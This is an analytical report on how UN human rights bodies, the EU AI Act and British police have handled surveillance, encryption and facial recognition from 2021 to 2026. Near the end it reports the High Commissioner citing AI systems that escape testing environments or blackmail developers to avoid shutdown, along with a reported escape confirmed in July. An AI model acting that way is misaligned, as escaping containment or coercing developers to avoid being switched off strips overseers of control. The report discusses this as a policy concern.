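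Hicks told the Council that scanning could also damage children's privacy, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022). She said the report's recommendations would do much to protect children online, though the summary does not include her reasons.

As in 2021, the analysis and the recommendations differ in strength. In paragraph 28, OHCHR wrote that states should not require general scanning without substantial further study of its effects and of ways to reduce the harm. In paragraph 57 (b), it asked them to avoid such requirements altogether. OHCHR would still let a judge authorise interference with one person's encrypted messages in a serious case. If the company has no key, the police will often have to hack that person's phone to read the messages, so OHCHR's defence of encryption makes its rules on hacking more important.

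The Global Encryption Coalition, whose steering committee had sent OHCHR a submission, called the report perhaps the UN's strongest endorsement of encryption. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about compulsory decryption in February 2024, in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case about a Russian order that required the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages. The court held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it could force a company to weaken the protection of all its users. The judgment did not settle the question of client-side scanning. The European Commission had proposed a law in May 2022 that could have made such scanning compulsory, but in November 2025 the EU's member states adopted a negotiating position without mandatory scanning.

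### The UN cybercrime convention

Compulsory decryption also came up in negotiations on a UN treaty against cybercrime. OHCHR's *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024), dated 22 July, objected that the draft allowed states to use intrusive powers against almost any crime that leaves a digital trail, left the choice of safeguards largely to each state, and gave states too few grounds for refusing to help one another. OHCHR also wanted negotiators to delete article 28 (4), under which a state might force a company, or even a single employee, to decrypt data or reveal flaws in software. Negotiators approved a treaty in August 2024. Global Partners Digital (2024), a digital rights group, considered it far short of the minimum safeguards. More than 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Pielemeier, Hickok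 and Anjum (2026), in *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, criticise the treaty for not requiring that an act be a crime in both states before they cooperate. They also report that states have postponed talks on the procedure of the treaty's governing conference until January 2027, and that a further protocol may add crimes.

### How public surveillance adds up

OHCHR cited a forecast that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras in 2021. Many of them can now analyse video as well as record it. Less than 2% of the network cameras sold in 2010 had built-in software for this, compared with over 40% in 2016.

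OHCHR described the danger of combining surveillance systems. Suppose a camera films a woman on her way to a political meeting. The recording alone doesn't identify her, but facial recognition can match her face to a named photo in a national identity database. Officials can then use her name to look up her friends and opinions on social media, and her benefits, migration or arrest records. They may also buy more data about her from a broker. Shopkeepers may have wanted the camera to deter thieves, and the government may have built the database to issue identity cards. Each system might pass the article 17 test on its own, but together they let a small team profile thousands of people.

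OHCHR therefore asked states to assess any new system together with existing laws and technology. It had made a similar point in 2021, but now it also asked states to consider how a future government might abuse the system and whether officials might gradually use it for new purposes. For example, a camera installed to count cars can later track drivers. OHCHR did not explain how to measure cumulative effects or how much weight to give a political change that may never come, so two honest assessors could easily disagree. Still, assessing each system in isolation would miss the cumulative effects.

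OHCHR also doubted that the benefits of public surveillance justify the intrusion. Most studies it cited found modest reductions at best in some crimes, such as theft from vehicles, and no general effect on violent crime. Its claim that a widely used gunshot detection system was wrong in 89% of cases is less well supported. One of its two sources, Chicago's inspector general, had found that alerts rarely led to evidence of a gun crime, which is a weaker finding because someone can fire a gun and leave no evidence.

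The 2022 report cited three surveys on the chilling effect of surveillance, for which OHCHR had given no figures in 2020. In a 2015 survey, 25% of the participants who knew of Edward Snowden, the man who exposed US mass surveillance, had changed how they used various technology platforms. In another, between 34% and 61% of writers, depending on the country, had avoided certain topics or considered doing so. In a Norwegian survey, 39% said they would avoid words that the police monitor. These results make a chilling effect online quite plausible, but they are self-reported and less useful as evidence about cameras.

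### Moratoriums and export controls

In paragraph 56 (g), OHCHR asked states for moratoriums on the domestic and cross-border sale and use of surveillance systems, such as hacking tools and biometric systems for use in public places, until adequate safeguards are in place. The moratorium proposed in 2021 covered only the use of remote biometric recognition. The new proposal also covers sales, as well as systems that classify people, for instance by sex or ethnic origin, without identifying them.

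The safeguards must include export controls. Before a company may sell high-risk surveillance technology abroad, the exporting state should require a public assessment. It should cover what the technology can do and how the buyer's country treats human rights, including whether independent bodies supervise surveillance there. A state with strict rules for its own police would therefore not meet the condition if it let its companies sell spyware abroad without such controls.

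OHCHR says that even after a moratorium ends, states should use biometric recognition in public places only against serious crimes or serious threats to public safety. It considers general monitoring of such places "almost invariably disproportionate". It also says states should regularly publish data on how well their systems work and give victims of unlawful surveillance an effective remedy.

It is less clear when a moratorium on hacking would end. OHCHR thought some states already had hacking laws that would comply with human rights law, but it did not say whether police in those states could continue hacking or had to wait until other countries caught up. OHCHR again named nobody to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, so any state could claim that its laws complied.

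## What governments and the UN did with the proposals, 2021 to 2026

The Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4 on 7 October 2021, about three weeks after the launch of the AI report. States noted OHCHR's reports "with interest" and agreed with much of the analysis. They expressed concern about reports that facial recognition is less accurate for women and non-white people, and about predictive algorithms that are likely to discriminate when their data are unrepresentative. They recognised that AI can seriously endanger privacy when it is used to track, profile or score people, and they listed emotion recognition among the technologies that need safeguards. But they did not endorse a ban or a moratorium. They asked governments to ensure that biometric recognition does not "enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to article 17 of the Covenant.

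The Council moved closer to OHCHR's position in resolution 54/21, which it adopted without a vote on 12 October 2023. States acknowledged that some applications of new technology "may not be compatible with international human rights law", which is the premise of OHCHR's proposed ban. They also stressed that remote biometric surveillance raises serious concerns about proportionality because it is highly intrusive and affects so many people. They again endorsed no ban or moratorium, and the text no longer mentioned emotion recognition.

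The Council did make one small change of wording that follows the logic of a moratorium. In 2021 it wanted governments to run digital and biometric identity programmes "with" safeguards in place, but in 2023 it wanted them to design and run these programmes "after" safeguards are in place. OHCHR had also asked for safeguards to come first, but for a much wider range of systems. The Council gave more support to human rights due diligence than to moratoriums, encouraging it in both resolutions and adding regular impact assessments in the second. It left out OHCHR's proposal for public registers of AI tools.

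The Council usually seeks consensus on such texts, which gives reluctant states influence over the wording. Its July 2023 resolution on new technologies, 53/29, referred to unacceptable risks from AI but included no ban or moratorium, according to ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023). Global Partners Digital (2023) regretted the omission. China and India still dissociated themselves from the consensus, and China's representative complained of "controversial content", as Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reported.

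The General Assembly came closest to OHCHR's proposed ban. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution that more than 120 other states backed (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). According to IISD, a research institute that quotes the passage, the resolution called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The wording on compliance closely resembles OHCHR's from 2021. However, the resolution isn't binding, and each government can decide whether compliance is impossible.

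### The EU's AI Act

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights told the Council in 2025 that states were increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding laws, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. The European Union's AI Act is the most important of these laws for OHCHR's proposals. It entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

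| OHCHR's proposal of 2021 | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ban social scoring | Bans it for governments and companies if the score leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated harm |
| Ban systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds | Bans the use of biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with some exceptions |
| Suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Bans live identification by the police, with exceptions; permits searches of recordings under conditions |
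| Suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until safeguards exist | Permits high-risk AI, subject to duties that the EU has postponed |

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included a ban on social scoring by public authorities and limits on live facial recognition, so the overlap is not evidence that OHCHR persuaded the EU.

Police may still identify people in real time to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law that allows this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. On this point the EU is stricter than OHCHR was in 2020, when it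 asked states only to consider requiring independent approval at protests.

In other respects the Act is much weaker than the proposals. It doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for national security. It bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so the ban doesn't cover police use, which had worried OHCHR most. The ban on biometric identification covers only "real-time" use. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches and allowed the police to identify participants by facial recognition and fine them. OHCHR had asked states never to use the technology in this way, and digital rights groups argued that Hungary was breaking the AI Act. But the ban may not apply if officers film a march and search for the faces days later. A very large crowd still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later announced that they would not penalise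 participants. The turnout is some evidence against a strong chilling effect, although nobody knows how many people stayed at home.

The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026. They include risk management, accuracy requirements, human oversight and the rules on police searches of recorded footage. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for areas such as policing, employment and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

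The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Data protection law also continues to apply. Still, OHCHR asked for a moratorium on the systems until safeguards were in place, and the EU has done the reverse by allowing the systems to be used while the safeguards are delayed.

### Regulated use, a moratorium or a ban

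London's Metropolitan Police has some of the best evidence for using facial recognition now. Its annual report on live facial recognition counted 962 arrests from 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 (about 0.5%) were false, compared with 81% in the 2019 British study. If these figures are right, a moratorium would have a real downside, because some of the people arrested would have stayed free and might have hurt someone.

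Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar argument in January 2020, when the European Commission was considering a temporary ban on facial recognition. He asked why governments should give up a tool that can find missing children if narrower rules could deal with the abuses. Microsoft nevertheless announced that June that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law governing it.

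By OHCHR's reasoning, the police have to show that scanning everyone was necessary, and the number of arrests alone doesn't show that. They would need to know how many of the 962 people they could have found by other means. The annual report has no such comparison. It does show that the cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. OHCHR can also argue that a moratorium speeds up legislation, because a government that wants the technology has to write the rules first.

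Italy's experience makes that last argument doubtful. In December 2021 it suspended facial-recognition video surveillance in public places until it had a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament then extended the deadline to the end of 2025 instead of passing the law. The suspension also exempted the police if the data protection authority gave a favourable opinion. Italy therefore restricted shops and town councils more tightly than the police, whose use of the technology concerned OHCHR most.

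Many campaigners consider any temporary measure too weak. In June 2021, Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and more than 150 other groups called for a ban on biometric recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. They argued that no safeguard can fix a technology that has to scan everyone to find one person. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, reports that civil society groups also want bans on emotion recognition and gender detection, which they believe violate rights by design.

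The case for banning emotion recognition is fairly strong because its scientific basis is weak. A permanent ban on facial recognition is harder to justify because it would stop the police from using the technology to look for a kidnapped child at one railway station for a few hours, even if a judge had approved the search. Under a proportionality test, that search is very different from monitoring a city every day. Campaigners can reply that the cameras and software have to be installed before the kidnapping, and that police will then find other uses for them. OHCHR's compromise can address this worry only if the conditions are strict and somebody other than the police decides whether they have been met.

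### Accuracy tests and the British experience

Britain is a useful test of those conditions because its police use facial recognition heavily and a national laboratory has measured its accuracy. In March 2023, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published a study of the live system used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. About 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups walked past the cameras among ordinary passers-by. With 10,000 people on the watchlist and the software at its recommended setting, it recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list and wrongly matched about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At lower settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than other groups.

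A later NPL test, which the Home Office published in December 2025, covered different software, which the police use to search the photographs in the Police National Database. NPL measured how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database still returned a match. At one low setting, the rates were:

- White people: 0.04%
- Asian people: 4.0%
- Black people: 5.5%
- Black men: 0.4%
- Black women: 9.9%

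In 1,000 such searches, the software would wrongly return a match for about 99 Black women and fewer than one white person. The Home Office replied that officers check every result. It had also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings without significant bias.

The police response to the bias matters more for OHCHR's proposal than the bias itself, because OHCHR had left open who should judge whether the technology still discriminated. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered a higher match threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The police set the threshold and judged the trade-off themselves, and they kept using the technology.

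Britain doesn't meet the legal condition well either. It has no statute specifically for police facial recognition, so forces rely on their general powers, data protection law and guidance. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges v. South Wales Police* that the force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist. The Home Office began a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. In January 2026, before there was any new law, it announced an increase in facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Britain does better on transparency, since the public can read the NPL tests and the Metropolitan Police's figures.

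OHCHR's objection to mass identification would apply even if the algorithm made no errors. The Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the facial data of people who don't match its watchlist. This is an important safeguard against mass identification, but it is only a rule about how the system is used. If a government instead stored the data, or compared every face with its passport photographs, a more accurate system would give it a more complete record of people's movements.

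### The UN's position in 2026

Two UN publications addressed these questions in June 2026. One was a paper on facial recognition that the Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism issued on 19 June, according to a notice from Nexa (2026), an internet research centre in Turin. The Special Rapporteur doesn't speak for OHCHR. The paper covers national security and counter-terrorism as well as ordinary policing, so it includes an area that the EU left out of the AI Act.

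OHCHR published its own report on 18 June, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report made due diligence, which had been one of several recommendations in 2021, the basis of states' duties whenever they design, buy, sell or operate AI. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* notes that the report also covers military uses, which were not among the four sectors of 2021. Governments had already accepted the principle of due diligence in resolutions 48/4 and 54/21, so OHCHR was building on the part of its programme that they had resisted least.

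On 7 September, Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, told the Council that he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. He asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, called for independent verification, and said he would write to the companies. As an example of the danger, he said that a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk named no system, but Stanciuc notes that OpenAI had confirmed such an escape in July.

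The 2021 report dealt with harm done by people who used AI to watch, sort or judge others, or who relied on its mistakes. Türk was now also worried about systems that act against their developers' wishes. The article 17 test is of little help with such systems, because a court can weigh a police measure against its aim, but when a system escapes there is no comparable measure to weigh. His example has a weakness as a red line, because developers may not discover that a system can escape until it has. The line would therefore depend on tests that safely reveal this ability beforehand, so independent verification is the more important part of his proposal.

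On 6 October, a month after the speech, the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. Egypt and Bangladesh led the group of states behind it, according to Gomaa (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper *Youm7*. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. States mentioned privacy and discrimination, as they had in 2021 and 2023, but also the environment, labour standards and languages with little digital data. They called for technology transfer and access to open models so that developing countries could participate fully. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

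Surveillance seems to be one of the gaps. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups regret that states did not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association, so the Council had probably not adopted OHCHR's proposed moratorium on biometric recognition. In April 2025, the Council had addressed biometrics and spyware in a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders that more than 50 countries co-sponsored, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN new resolution on human rights defenders*. In November 2026, Norway led another resolution on defenders and digital technology at the General Assembly, which ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) calls a landmark. These resolutions matter to activists targeted by a government, but OHCHR intended its moratorium to protect everyone who passes a camera.
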